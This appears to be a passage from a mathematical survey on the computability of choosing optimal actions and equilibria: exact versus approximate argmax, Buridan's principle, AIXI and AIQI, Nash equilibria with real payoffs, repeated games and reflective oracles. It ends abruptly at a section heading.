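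If a program always halts and its choice depends only on u and v, it computes a function from pairs of real numbers to the set {A, B}. Such a computable function is continuous, and a continuous function on the plane with only two possible values is constant, so the program would choose the same action whatever the values were. Any program that always halts, and chooses A when A is much better and B when B is much better, must therefore sometimes choose differently for two names of the same values. *Semantics, Specification Logic, and Hoare Logic of Exact Real Computation* (2016) describes this as inherent to reliable computation with real numbers.

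Two agents with identical beliefs and goals can therefore act differently, which matters for arguments that assume they choose alike. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) discusses the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, in which an agent plays against an identical copy. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. If an agent expects its copy to make the same decision, it can treat its own cooperation as evidence that the copy will cooperate too.

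Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3, mutual defection pays 1, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If r is the probability that the other player makes the same choice, cooperating is worth 3r and defecting is worth r + 5(1 − r) = 5 − 4r. At r = 1 the values are 3 and 1, so a small tolerance doesn't change the choice. Near r = 5/7 the values are almost equal, so two agents with the same beliefs and goals may choose differently because they round differently, unless they are exact copies running the same deterministic program on the same inputs.

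### Choosing at random

Randomizing does not make the exact argmax computable. Suppose a program chooses A with probability p(u, v), where p is a computable real function and therefore continuous. The exact argmax requires p = 1 whenever u > v and p = 0 whenever u < v, so p would have to jump as u rises past v, which a continuous function cannot do.

Letting the probability depend on the names does not help either. If the program has any chance of choosing A when it reads 1/2, 1/2, … for both values, it does so after finitely many entries and coin tosses. The same tosses make it choose A when B is slightly better but the names begin with the same entries. So a program that is certain to be right whenever the values differ can never answer at this tie. An oracle avoids this problem because it can switch to randomizing when the values are exactly equal.

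A continuous rule can still get close to the highest expected value. The program can choose A with probability 1/2 + (u − v)/(2ε), cut off at 0 and 1. If the values differ by d < ε, it picks the worse action with probability 1/2 − d/(2ε), so its expected loss is d(1/2 − d/(2ε)), which is at most ε/8.

With this rule, agents that assign the same values choose each action with the same probability, but separate coin tosses may lead them to different actions. If they share the coin tosses, they choose the same action with probability 1. Both agents read the tosses as the binary digits of a random number r and choose A if r is less than p(u, v). The comparison ends unless r equals p(u, v), which has probability 0, and its result does not depend on how either agent approximated the values.

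### Buridan's principle

A similar problem arises in physics. In the philosophical puzzle of Buridan's ass, an ass starves halfway between two bales of hay because it has no reason to prefer either. Lamport (1984), in *Buridan's Principle*, places the bales at positions 0 and 1 and assumes that the ass's position after a time t is a continuous function of its starting position. An ass that starts at either bale stays there. By continuity, for any t, however large, some starting positions leave the ass strictly between the bales at time t. Lamport concludes that no device can guarantee a discrete decision within a bounded time if the decision depends on a continuous range of inputs.

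A rule such as "go left if undecided" does not help, because the ass must then decide whether it is undecided. Lamport argues that random vibrations do not help either. They prevent anyone from starving the ass on purpose, but they are as likely to keep it undecided as to push it toward a choice.

Computer engineers ran into the problem in arbiters, circuits that make a discrete choice based on a continuous input. A processor may check for a signal from an external device just as that signal is changing. Either answer would be acceptable, but the circuit may stay for a while at 2.5 volts, which some components read as 0 and others as 1. In a well-designed circuit, the probability that the output is still between 0 and 1 falls exponentially with time, so a short extra wait makes the chance of failure negligible.

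Buridan's principle applies when a sensor converts a continuous quantity into digits, before the program starts to choose. It is consistent with the result that an agent can choose within ε of the best in finite time, because a program that does this starts from fractions, which are already discrete. An agent that calculates its values from source code and stored data does not face that difficulty.

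The principle assumes that physical systems are continuous, which no experiment of finite precision can establish. An experiment also cannot show that a decision would take forever. Lamport draws the practical lesson that a decision may occasionally take much longer than expected. For example, a specially designed test can make an arbiter that normally decides in a microsecond hang for milliseconds. He analyzes one proposed counterexample from quantum mechanics and finds that it fails, but offers no general proof for quantum mechanics.

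### AIXI

AIXI combines the argmax with a very broad set of beliefs about the world. At each step, the agent takes an action a and receives an observation and a reward r between 0 and 1, together called a percept e. An environment specifies the probability of each percept, given the history h and the action. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) consider all environments whose probabilities are lower semicomputable. These include programs that may stop producing percepts, so the probabilities of the next percept may add up to less than 1. Such an assignment is called a semimeasure.

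AIXI's beliefs are a weighted sum ξ of all these environments, each with a positive weight determined by a fixed universal computer. With a discount factor γ, the value of a history is

W(h) = max over a of Σ_e ξ(e | h, a) · [(1 − γ)r + γW(hae)],

where hae is the history extended by the action and the percept. AIXI takes an action that attains the maximum.

The belief ξ is one source of non-computability. It is only lower semicomputable, and the probability of the next percept, a ratio of two such numbers, is only limit-computable. Leike and Hutter cite the same result for Solomonoff's prior, the corresponding mixture for pure prediction, from their companion paper *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. Maximizing expected value is a separate source of non-computability, which remains even when the agent knows its environment.

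Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is not computable for any choice of universal computer. Suppose a program computed AIXI's policy. Then there would be a computable environment that gives no reward while the agent follows this policy and a reward of 1 at every step after it first deviates. This environment has some positive weight w in ξ, and its weight never falls below w, because its outputs always match what the agent observes. As AIXI keeps receiving no reward, the reward it expects from its own policy approaches 0. Eventually this expected reward falls below w, while deviating is worth at least w, so the policy is not optimal and cannot be AIXI's.

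This argument does not rule out a computable policy within a fixed ε of optimal, because w may be smaller than ε. But Leike and Hutter show that, for some universal computers, any policy within 1/9 of optimal for every finite lifetime would solve the halting problem.

### Why a tolerance lowers the level

Leike and Hutter classify agents by the oracle, if any, needed to compute them. Level 0 contains what ordinary programs can compute. Level 1 contains what programs with a halting oracle can compute, which is everything limit-computable. Level 2 requires an oracle for the halting problem of level-1 programs, and so on. The table gives the levels at which they prove that a suitable policy exists.

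| Agent | Exactly optimal | Within ε of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that knows its computable environment | 1 | 0 |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, counting all rewards | 2 | 1 |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, counting only rewards in histories that never end | 3 | 2 |

Accepting any action within ε of the best lowers the level by one in every row. Suppose the values are limit-computable, and a program always picks the action with the highest current guess. If two actions tie, their guesses may overtake each other forever, in which case the program never settles on one. Suppose instead that it switches only when another action's guess is more than ε/2 higher. Once every guess is within ε/8 of its limit, each switch raises the true value by at least ε/4, so the program can switch only finitely many more times. The final action is within 3ε/4 of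 the best.

For exactly optimal policies, Leike and Hutter break ties by a fixed order of preference, which requires detecting when actions have equal value. Deciding whether two real numbers are equal is strictly harder than LLPO. If any tied action is acceptable and the values are computable, the optimal policies are the infinite paths of a computable tree. We infer from the low basis theorem that at least one optimal policy is low, which is stronger than being limit-computable.

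The last row of the table uses the original definition of AIXI's value. Leike and Hutter show its effect with an environment where one action gives a reward of 1 and ends the world, and another gives a tiny reward but lets the world continue without further rewards. The original AIXI chooses the tiny reward. Counting all rewards corrects this and also lowers the level by one. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) extend AIXI to goals other than reward and find slightly better computability when they treat the missing probability as ignorance about what happens next rather than as a chance of death.

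The tolerance can shrink towards 0 over time at any computable rate without raising the level, so the agent's loss can also approach 0.

### An agent designed to be nearly optimal

*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, an agent that aims only at ε-optimality. AIQI uses a weighted mixture of predictors to predict the total reward that will follow each action, without modeling its environment. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted total, but with a small probability τ it picks an action at random.

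Kim and Lee prove that for any ε > 0, with suitable settings, AIQI's value eventually stays within ε of optimal with probability 1. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, their conditions allow τ = 0.001, predictions over the next 66 steps, and rounding total rewards to multiples of 0.001. They cite an earlier theorem that no deterministic agent, including AIXI, achieves this in general for ε below 1/4.

AIQI still takes an exact argmax over its predictions, but this is easy to relax. We infer from Kim and Lee's proof that if AIQI took any action whose prediction is within δ of the highest, their bound on the loss would grow by at most δ/(1 − γ). It is harder to ensure that the mixture includes a correct predictor of AIQI's own rewards, which depend on how AIQI acts and therefore on the mixture itself. Kim and Lee do this with a reflective oracle, which also handles the contrarian machine.

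## Finding a Nash equilibrium when payoffs are real numbers

An agent that compares the values of its own actions plays a one-player game. When several agents choose at once, the value of each action also depends on what the others do. A finite game has finitely many players, finitely many actions for each, and a payoff to every player for every combination of actions. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each of a player's actions, and the players randomize independently. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of mixed strategies in which no player can raise its expected payoff by changing only its own strategy. John Nash proved that every finite game has one, and the usual proofs rely on Brouwer's or Kakutani's fixed-point theorem.

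Agents that model each other as rational reach a Nash equilibrium if they correctly predict each other's mixed strategies. Each agent then plays a strategy with the highest expected payoff against the others, so none can gain by changing its own. Crook and Pauly (2021), in *The Weihrauch degree of finding Nash equilibria in multiplayer games*, add that if each agent can compute its own part of an equilibrium, the agents together can compute all of it. So if no program can find equilibria, it is doubtful that rational agents would play them.

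With one player and two actions, finding an equilibrium is the comparison problem LLPO, so no program can do it for all real payoffs. A second player adds a new difficulty.

### A small change that moves every equilibrium

*How discontinuous is Computing Nash Equilibria?* (Pauly, 2009) uses a variant of Matching Pennies. The row player wins *a* if both players choose heads, *b* if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise. The column player loses whatever the row player wins.

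Let a and b be positive, and let y be the probability that the column player chooses heads. Heads is then worth ay to the row player, and tails b(1 − y). If one were worth more, the row player would always choose it, the column player would always avoid it, and the row player would want to switch. So ay = b(1 − y), which gives y = b/(a + b). The same reasoning gives the row player the same probability of heads.

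In the game's only equilibrium, both players choose heads with probability 0.9 if a = ε and b = 9ε, and with probability 0.1 if a = 9ε and b = ε. No payoff differs by more than 8ε between the two cases, so an arbitrarily small change in payoffs can change the equilibrium this much.

A program that has read only finitely many entries of the name 0, 0, 0, … for both a and b cannot rule out either of these games if ε is small enough. No approximation of y is close to both 0.9 and 0.1, so no single program finds an equilibrium for every game with real payoffs.

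Only 9ε is at stake in these games, but the same jump can change a player's payoff by much more. Suppose the row player also receives 10 whenever the column player chooses heads. This bonus doesn't affect either player's comparison of its own actions, so the equilibria stay the same. But the row player's expected payoff is now about 9 in one game and about 1 in the other.

### Each computable game has a computable equilibrium

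Baigger's map has no computable fixed point, but a finite game with computable payoffs always has a computable equilibrium. The proof starts by fixing the set of actions that each player may use. A combination of strategies is then an equilibrium if, for every player, all the actions in that player's set are equally good and no other action is better. These conditions are inequalities between polynomials in the unknown probabilities, whose coefficients come from the payoffs.

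By a theorem of Alfred Tarski, if such a system has a real solution, it has one in which every coordinate is a root of a nonzero one-variable polynomial whose coefficients come from the payoffs by arithmetic. A nonzero polynomial has finitely many roots, so each root is isolated, and a program that contains rational bounds around the root can compute it, as with an isolated fixed point. We derive the existence of a computable equilibrium from Tarski's theorem this way. The program depends on facts about the game, such as which coefficients are zero, that no program can determine from the payoffs in general.

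When all payoffs are integers, a program can find an equilibrium exactly. A two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium in which every probability is rational. According to Crook and Pauly, Bubelis showed in 1979 that for any algebraic number between 0 and 1, there is a three-player game with rational payoffs in which one player uses that number as a probability in every equilibrium.

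Exact equilibria can also be very long to write down. For every n ≥ 4, Orzech and Rinard (2026), in *Nash Equilibria with Derangement Degree Probabilities*, construct an n-player game with integer payoffs, two actions per player and only one equilibrium. The equilibrium's probabilities cannot be written using only whole numbers, arithmetic and roots. With ten players, the game has 10,240 payoffs, but the simplest polynomial with one of these probabilities as a root has more than 1.3 million nonzero coefficients.

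### Dividing by a number that may be zero

Pauly showed that finding equilibria of two-player games reduces to a problem called robust division. Given two real numbers with 0 ≤ a ≤ b, robust division must return a/b if b is positive, and may return any number between 0 and 1 if b = 0. This is hard because no program can decide whether b is positive or zero. An equilibrium of the variant of Matching Pennies with payoffs a and b − a gives a valid answer, because the column player's probability of tails is a/b whenever b is positive.

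Finding an equilibrium of a two-player game has the same Weihrauch degree as performing finitely many robust divisions in parallel, where no division uses the result of another. One game can perform several divisions if the players play several games of Matching Pennies at once and each player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs in those games. Any equilibrium of the combined game contains an equilibrium of each component.

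In the other direction, the program first needs sets of actions on which an equilibrium exists. It can confirm when a choice of sets allows no equilibrium, so finitely many comparisons are enough to pick sets that allow one. With two players, the remaining conditions are linear inequalities, and the program eliminates the unknowns one at a time, which involves dividing by coefficients that may be zero. An inequality with a zero coefficient places no bound on the unknown, but robust division may return an arbitrary one. Pauly's procedure lets bounds from larger coefficients override those from smaller ones, so the arbitrary bounds cause no errors.

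Robust division is strictly harder than comparison. A fixed number of comparisons has only finitely many possible results, but the quotient of two tiny numbers can be anything between 0 and 1. In games that have an equilibrium without randomization, finding one requires only comparisons and is therefore easier.

Pauly also considered correlated equilibria. In these, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random and tells each player its own part, and no player gains by disobeying. Finding a correlated equilibrium has the same degree as finding a Nash equilibrium, even though, for integer payoffs, several questions about correlated equilibria have fast algorithms while the same questions about Nash equilibria are NP-hard. Restricting the games to zero-sum ones, where one player's gain is the other's loss, does not lower the degree either.

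### More than two players

Pauly remarked in 2009 that the two-player proofs extend to any number of players, but Crook and Pauly later treated the case of three or more players as open. In that case, the probability that two opponents choose a particular pair of actions is a product of two unknowns, so the equilibrium conditions are no longer linear.

Crook and Pauly again begin by choosing the sets of actions. They then solve the polynomial inequalities by cylindrical algebraic decomposition, which removes variables one at a time until only one is left. It finds the roots of the resulting polynomials, picks sample points at and between the roots, and substitutes them back to recover the other variables. The standard method tests whether coefficients are zero, which is impossible here. Crook and Pauly instead keep a finite list of candidates that covers every case, and discard those that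 turn out not to be solutions.

This method needs at most two rounds of robust divisions, where the second round may use results from the first. The two-player result shows that at least one round is necessary. Crook and Pauly think one round is probably enough for any number of players, but leave the question open. Their two-round bound already implies that a program can reduce finding an equilibrium of any finite game to finding equilibria of two two-player games in sequence. The program computes the first two-player game from the original, uses any equilibrium of the first to compute the second, and turns any equilibrium of the second into an equilibrium of the original.

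For any number of players, finding an equilibrium is strictly easier than WKL. A solver for WKL can find equilibria, but WKL does not reduce to finding equilibria. If it did, the reduction would turn a computable tree with no computable path into a computable game. That game has a computable equilibrium, which the reduction would turn back into a computable path through the tree, a contradiction. We derived this argument ourselves, and Pauly proved the two-player case by a different method.

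Crook and Pauly also show that a single program finds the equilibrium in every game that has exactly one. If all equilibria of a game give a player the same payoff, a program can compute that payoff even when it can't find an equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games have this property. In the variant of Matching Pennies, the row player's equilibrium payoff is ab/(a + b), which approaches 0 as a and b do, although the equilibrium strategies change discontinuously there.

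### Random guesses that can fail

Brattka, Gherardi and Hölzl showed that a Las Vegas algorithm, which must detect its own failures, can find equilibria for two players. Crook and Pauly extend this to any number of players. Robust division for b between 0 and 1 already shows the idea.

1. With probability 1/2, guess that b = 0. Otherwise, guess that b is at least 2^−n, choosing each n = 1, 2, 3, … with probability 2^−(n+1).
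2. If the guess is b = 0, output 0, and report a failure if b turns out to be positive.
3. If the guess is b ≥ 2^−n, approximate b until either b > 2^−(n+1) or b < 2^−n is certain. In the first case compute a/b, and in the second report a failure.

If b = 0, this succeeds with probability 1/2. If b = 2^−10, it succeeds only when n is at least 10, which happens with probability about 0.001. The chance of success has no positive lower bound that holds for all inputs. Brattka, Gherardi and Hölzl proved that no Las Vegas algorithm for this problem has a positive lower bound on its chance of success that can be computed from the input.

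A machine that doesn't have to detect its failures can do better. It guesses b = 0 or b > 0 with equal probability, and if it guesses b > 0, it waits until it can confirm this. One of the two guesses is right, so it succeeds with probability at least 1/2, but if it guesses b > 0 when b = 0, it waits forever. Crook and Pauly show that such a machine can find equilibria with a minimum chance of success that can be computed from the numbers of players and actions.

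### Games that never end

Games with infinitely many moves can be harder. Suppose two players take turns, and one of them wins if the sequence of moves never leaves a given tree. If the other player's moves have no effect, winning means following an infinite path through the tree. Le Roux and Pauly (2014), in *Weihrauch degrees of finding equilibria in sequential games*, show that finding an equilibrium in such games has the same degree as WKL. A subgame-perfect equilibrium must remain an equilibrium from every position, including those the players never reach. For a related class of games between players with opposite preferences, they show that finding one is as hard as finding the limit of a convergent sequence with no known error bound.

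In a repeated game, the players play the same finite game infinitely often and remember all earlier moves. Much of the early research on limited players used finite automata, machines with a fixed amount of memory. Every automaton has a best response that is also an automaton, but there may be no automaton that can find it. Arbitrary programs can find these responses. However, Nachbar and Zame (1996) showed in *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* that in a large class of repeated games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, some computable strategies have no computable best response.

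*A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* (Dargaj and Simonsen, 2020) uses the same basic idea for players who care only about their long-run average payoff. For example, a Prisoner's Dilemma can have payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. In this game, a simplified version of the paper's opponent works as follows.

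- Rounds 2, 4, 8, 16, … are tests. In test number i, the player guesses the output of program i by cooperating for 1 or defecting for 0.
- Between rounds, the opponent runs all the programs tested so far for a little longer.
- The opponent cooperates until it sees that a guess was wrong or that the player defected outside a test. After that it defects forever.

The opponent is computable because it never has to determine whether a program will halt. It never catches a player with a consistent guesser, and that player earns an average of 3 per round, since the tests make up a vanishing share of the rounds. No program is a consistent guesser, so the opponent eventually catches any computable player who cooperates outside the tests. From then on, that player earns at most 1 per round.

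Dargaj and Simonsen prove that, for average payoffs, the opponent has a computable strategy with a best response but no computable best response if and only if the opponent can hold the player below the player's highest possible payoff. The opponent cannot do this in Matching Pennies, because a player who can simulate a deterministic opponent wins every round.

Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, prove a stronger result for the Prisoner's Dilemma. They give a polynomial-time opponent against which no computable player comes close to the best possible average payoff, even ignoring mistakes in any finite number of opening rounds.

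Discounting weakens late punishments for wrong guesses. If each round counts γ times as much as the one before, a punishment that starts in round T lowers the total payoff by at most a constant times γ^T, and T may be very large because a program may run for a very long time before it reveals an error. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting also brings an immediate gain, which may outweigh a late punishment. A test must therefore offset this gain so that neither guess yields a higher payoff before any punishment starts.

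A simpler game avoids this complication. Suppose the player's payoff is 1 when the opponent is kind and 0 when it is harsh, whatever the player does. The opponent treats the player's action in round i as a guess about program i, and becomes harsh forever once it sees an error. Every error then lowers the player's total payoff, so only a consistent guesser is a best response. We therefore conclude that non-computable best responses can occur for any discount factor between 0 and 1.

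But for a fixed γ below 1, a late error barely changes the total payoff, so a program can get within any chosen ε of the best possible payoff against any computable opponent. With the payoffs above, γ = 0.9 and total payoffs scaled by 1 − γ, the payoffs after round 57 add up to less than 0.01. The player can simulate the opponent against all 2^57 sequences of its own moves in the first 57 rounds and follow the best one. As γ approaches 1, the number of rounds it must simulate grows without limit. Fortnow and Whang's negative result also holds for a single strategy that must remain nearly optimal as γ approaches 1.

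### Approximate equilibria and the problem of agreeing on one

In an ε-equilibrium, no player can gain more than ε by changing its strategy. A program can find one for any finite game with real payoffs by rounding each payoff to a rational number within ε/2 of it and then finding an exact equilibrium of the rounded game. Rounding changes every expected payoff by at most ε/2, so this equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium of the original game.

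An ε-equilibrium may be far from any exact one. In the variant of Matching Pennies with a = 0.001 and b = 0.009, every pair of strategies is a 0.01-equilibrium, because neither player can gain more than 0.009 by changing strategy. A computable player also can't choose among approximate equilibria in a way that depends only on the payoffs.

To show this, consider a game in which two players each choose A or B. Each receives 1 if their choices match, and a player who chooses A also receives t, which may be negative. Let p and q be the row and column players' probabilities of choosing A. If t = 2, both probabilities are at least 0.99 in any 0.01-equilibrium, and if t = −2, both are at most 0.01. Suppose some rule selects a 0.01-equilibrium for every t, and p and q vary continuously with t. Then as t falls from 2 to −2, p must equal 3/4 at some point and 1/4 at a later one.

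When p = 3/4, the row player must be nearly indifferent, so the difference between its two actions' payoffs, 2q − 1 + t, is at most 0.04 in size. If t were 0 or more, A would be better for the column player by at least 1/2, so q would be at least 0.98 and the difference would be at least 0.96. So t must be negative when p = 3/4. By symmetry, t must be positive when p = 1/4. But t was falling, so it can't be negative at the earlier point and positive at the later one.

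No such rule exists, so a program that finds 0.01-equilibria must sometimes give different answers for two names of the same payoffs. Two players who run the same program on different approximations may therefore aim for different equilibria. With t = 0, if the row player chooses A expecting both to choose A, and the column player chooses B expecting both to choose B, they each receive 0, although either could get 1 by switching. They can avoid this by agreeing on the same rounded payoffs before they run the program.

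Players who share coin tosses can also solve the problem if they accept an approximate correlated equilibrium. The conditions for such an equilibrium are linear in the probabilities, so any weighted average of two of a game's approximate correlated equilibria is another. A program can compute correlated equilibria for a fine grid of games with rational payoffs, then average the equilibria of the grid games near the actual game, using weights that vary continuously with the payoffs. We infer that the resulting distribution depends only on the payoffs, not on how each player approximates them. The players can then use their shared tosses to draw the same combination of actions with probability 1.

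## An oracle that answers questions about machines using the same oracle

Each game in the previous section came with a list of players. An agent in the world usually has no such list, because the other agents are ordinary parts of its environment. Fallenstein and colleagues introduced reflective oracles so that a program could reason about such an environment. All programs share one oracle, and any program can query it about any program, including itself.

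A probabilistic oracle machine is a program that can toss coins and query an oracle O. A query (T, x, p) consists of a machine T, an input x and a rational number p between 0 and 1. The question is roughly whether T outputs 1 on input x with probability above p when T uses the same oracle. The oracle answers 1 for "above" and 0 for "below". Its answer may be random, with fresh randomness for every call, so a single function O(T, x, p), the probability that the answer is 1, describes the whole oracle.

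For a given T and x, let λ(1) be the probability that T halts with output 1, and λ(0) the probability that it halts with output 0. They may add up to less than 1, since T may never halt. The oracle is reflective if every T and x have a cutoff q with

λ(1) ≤ q ≤ 1 − λ(0)

such that O(T, x, p) = 1 whenever p < q and O(T, x, p) = 0 whenever p > q. At p = q, the oracle may answer 1 with any probability.

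If T outputs 0 or 1 with probability 1, both bounds equal λ(1), so the cutoff q is the probability that T outputs 1. For the contrarian machine, q = 1/2. Suppose instead that T outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and runs forever with probability 0.2. Then q can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.5. If q = 0.4, the oracle answers questions about T as if T output 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6.

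The oracle can't report that a machine runs forever, although it would be simpler if it could. *Multibit reflective oracles*, a post by Benja Fallenstein, explains that a machine could then query the oracle about whether it runs forever itself, and do the opposite of the answer.

Researchers have handled machines that may not halt in several ways. jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, reports that an early version of the oracle answered 0 about any program that did not halt for every possible oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues state their main definition only for machines that halt with probability 1, and prove the version with a cutoff in an appendix. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, let the oracle randomize at every p between λ(1) and 1 − λ(0). Wyeth and colleagues returned to a single cutoff, which is easier to extend to machines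 with more than two outputs.

### Why reflective oracles exist

For a short list of queries about machines, a Nash equilibrium supplies the oracle's answers. Suppose the list has n queries, and each machine halts with probability 1 whatever the oracle answers, calls the oracle at most B times, and uses only queries from the list. Fallenstein and colleagues turn the list into a game with n(2B + 1) players. For each query (T, p), a main player chooses between action 0, which has payoff p, and action 1, whose payoff is the probability that T outputs 1. The player's equilibrium probability of choosing 1 serves as O(T, p).

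The contrarian machine at p = 1/2 leads to a game with three players. If the main player chooses action 1 with probability s, action 1 has a payoff of 1 − s and action 0 has a payoff of 1/2. Above s = 1/2, action 1 has the lower payoff, so the player would never choose it, and below s = 1/2 it has the higher payoff, so the player would always choose it. The equilibrium is therefore s = 1/2, where the two payoffs are equal.

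The remaining players provide independent random answers for the machines' oracle calls. Each main player has B copies, which must choose 1 with the same probability as the original. To enforce this, each copy plays a variant of Matching Pennies against an auxiliary player. If the copy chose 1 more often than the original, the auxiliary player's best response would make 0 the copy's better action, and if it chose 1 less often, the best response would make 1 better.

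The payoffs of this game are computable. A finite game with computable payoffs has a computable equilibrium, so we infer that every finite list of this kind has a computable set of consistent answers.

An oracle for all machines has to satisfy infinitely many conditions at once. The general proof uses two tables. The table *query* gives, for each query, a probability that the oracle answers 1, and the table *eval* gives a proposed cutoff for each machine. A machine here includes the current contents of its tapes, and therefore its input, so each step of a computation turns one machine into another.

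Given a pair of tables, the proof permits a new pair (query′, eval′) if it satisfies these rules:

- query′(T, p) is 1 if eval(T) > p, 0 if eval(T) < p, and any number from 0 to 1 if eval(T) = p.
- If T halts at its next step with output 0 or 1, eval′(T) is that output. If it halts with any other output, eval′(T) is arbitrary.
- If T's next step turns it into N without randomness, eval′(T) = eval(N).
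- If T tosses a coin, eval′(T) is the average of eval over the possible next machines, weighted by their probabilities.
- If T calls the oracle, eval′(T) is the same kind of average, with the probabilities taken from *query*.

If a pair of tables is among its own permitted successors, induction on n shows that eval(T) is at least the probability that T outputs 1 within n steps, and at most 1 minus the probability that it outputs 0 within n steps. This holds for n = 0 because eval(T) lies between 0 and 1. Each further step averages the bounds with the same weights as *eval*, so the inequalities still hold. As n grows, the bounds approach λ(1) and 1 − λ(0), so eval(T) is a valid cutoff and *query* is a reflective oracle.

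Ky Fan's extension of Kakutani's theorem to infinitely many dimensions shows that such a pair exists. The permitted successors of any pair form a non-empty convex set, since each rule either fixes an entry or allows a whole interval. The graph of the map from pairs to their permitted successors is also closed. If a sequence of tables has values evalₙ(T) that converge to a number above p, the values eventually exceed p, so the new answers are eventually all 1 and their limit is 1. If the values converge to exactly p, the answers may converge to anything, but the rule for equality permits any answer. As with the contrarian machine, the proof depends on the freedom to randomize at equality.

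If a machine cycles through the same states forever, the rules only require *eval* to have the same value in each state, so the fixed point may assign it any cutoff. Leike and colleagues note that the proof is non-constructive and uses the axiom of choice.

### Recovering the cutoff by binary search

A program with access to the oracle can find q to any accuracy. It starts with the interval [0, 1] and repeatedly asks about the midpoint. An answer of 1 means q is at or above the midpoint, and 0 means q is at or below it. If q = 0.3, the program asks about 1/2 and gets 0, asks about 1/4 and gets 1, then asks about 3/8 and gets 0. The interval is now [1/4, 3/8]. After n queries, its width is always 2^−n.

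If a midpoint equals q, the oracle may answer at random, but either answer is safe because q is an endpoint of both halves, so both contain it. Two runs can therefore produce different names, but both name q. The search only sends T's source code to the oracle and never runs T.

The program can also output 1 with probability exactly q. It compares q with a random number r made from coin tosses, as in the rule for agents that share their tosses, and outputs 1 if r < q and 0 if r > q. So for every machine T there is a machine that halts with probability 1 and gives each output at least as often as T does.

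If T predicts the next bit of a sequence from the earlier bits, the cutoffs determine the probability of every finite string, as a product of one factor per bit. These probabilities form a measure, called the completion of T, in which the probabilities of x0 and x1 always add up to that of x. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) notes that programs with access to O can compute all completions uniformly. Two machines with identical output probabilities may have different completions, because the oracle may choose different cutoffs for them. Under the looser definition of Leike and colleagues, the search may converge to a different number each time, so they define the completion by the average limit.

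An always-halting completion can differ a lot from the original machine. Let S be a machine that narrows an interval around its own cutoff q until it can confirm that q is below or above 1/2, then outputs 1 if q is below and 0 if q is above. If q were below 1/2, S would output 1 with probability 1, which would require q = 1. If q were above 1/2, S would output 0 with probability 1, which would require q = 0. So q = 1/2, and S never halts because the interval always contains 1/2, but its completion is a fair coin toss.

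### No reflective oracle is computable

An oracle is computable if one program can approximate O(T, x, p) to any accuracy for every query. Such a program would solve the consistent guessing problem, which no program can solve.

For each ordinary program i, let Tᵢ be a machine that runs program i and copies its output if that output is 0 or 1. If program i outputs 1, the cutoff of Tᵢ and O(Tᵢ, 1/2) are both 1; if it outputs 0, both are 0. If program i never halts, O(Tᵢ, 1/2) can be any number from 0 to 1. So a program that approximates O(Tᵢ, 1/2) to within 1/4, then guesses 1 if the result is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise, would correctly guess the output of every program that halts with 0 or 1.

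Every consistent guesser has PA degree, so every reflective oracle does too. Conversely, any object of PA degree can compute a consistent guesser, according to *Probabilistic Inductive Inference*, a survey of learning by randomized machines.

Coin tosses cannot replace the oracle either. Suppose a probabilistic program without an oracle answered every query with the right probabilities. Another program could query it once about each Tᵢ at p = 1/2 and store the answers, which would form a consistent guesser with probability 1. But no program with coin tosses produces a consistent guesser with positive probability. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* shows that a computable oracle is possible if it only has to be accurate about machines with a short running time.

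### Two machines that use each other's probabilities

The reduction from consistent guessing relies on programs that may never halt. The next example, which adapts a known proof of Brouwer's theorem from reflective oracles, shows that these programs are not the only obstacle. (As a proof of Brouwer's theorem the argument is circular, since the existence of the oracles rests on Kakutani's theorem.)

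Let h = (h₁, h₂) be Baigger's computable map of the square, which has no computable fixed point. Kleene's recursion theorem lets us write machines M₁ and M₂ that can each use both machines' source code. Let q₁ and q₂ be their cutoffs. For j = 1 and 2, Mⱼ works as follows.

1. It uses binary search to produce names of q₁ and q₂.
2. It applies the program for hⱼ to these names, which gives a name of hⱼ(q₁, q₂).
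3. It compares this number with a random number r, and outputs 1 if r is smaller and 0 if r is larger.

The program for hⱼ reads only finitely many entries of the names for each approximation, so Mⱼ can interleave the three steps. If the oracle randomizes during a search, Mⱼ may get a different name in each run. But hⱼ is a computable real function, so every name gives the same value hⱼ(q₁, q₂). Mⱼ therefore outputs 1 with probability exactly hⱼ(q₁, q₂), and it halts with probability 1.

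Because both machines halt with probability 1, their output probabilities determine the oracle's cutoffs. These cutoffs must satisfy q₁ = h₁(q₁, q₂) and q₂ = h₂(q₁, q₂), so (q₁, q₂) is a fixed point of h. Therefore, under every reflective oracle, at least one of the two probabilities is non-computable.

Binary search converges to a point in [0, 1] whatever answers it receives, so M₁ and M₂ halt with probability 1 under any oracle. We infer that restricting the definition to machines that halt with probability 1, as Fallenstein and colleagues first do, does not make the oracle computable. The example also shows why their finite game requires a limit on the number of calls. M₁ and M₂ query the oracle about only two machines, but they may use unboundedly many thresholds p.

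We can strengthen the example by replacing Baigger's map with the one built from the guessing tree. Every fixed point of the new map has PA degree, and the output probabilities of two halting machines then encode a guess about every program. A single machine that applies a computable function to its own cutoff is not enough, because every computable map from the interval to itself has a computable fixed point.

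When h has several fixed points, each one occurs under some reflective oracle. This follows because Fallenstein and colleagues prove that, for a set of machines that query the oracle only about one another, any consistent answers extend to a complete reflective oracle. For a single machine that applies the plateau map to its own cutoff, q can be any value in the middle third when a = 0, but for any other a, q is the same under every reflective oracle.

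### An oracle computed in the limit

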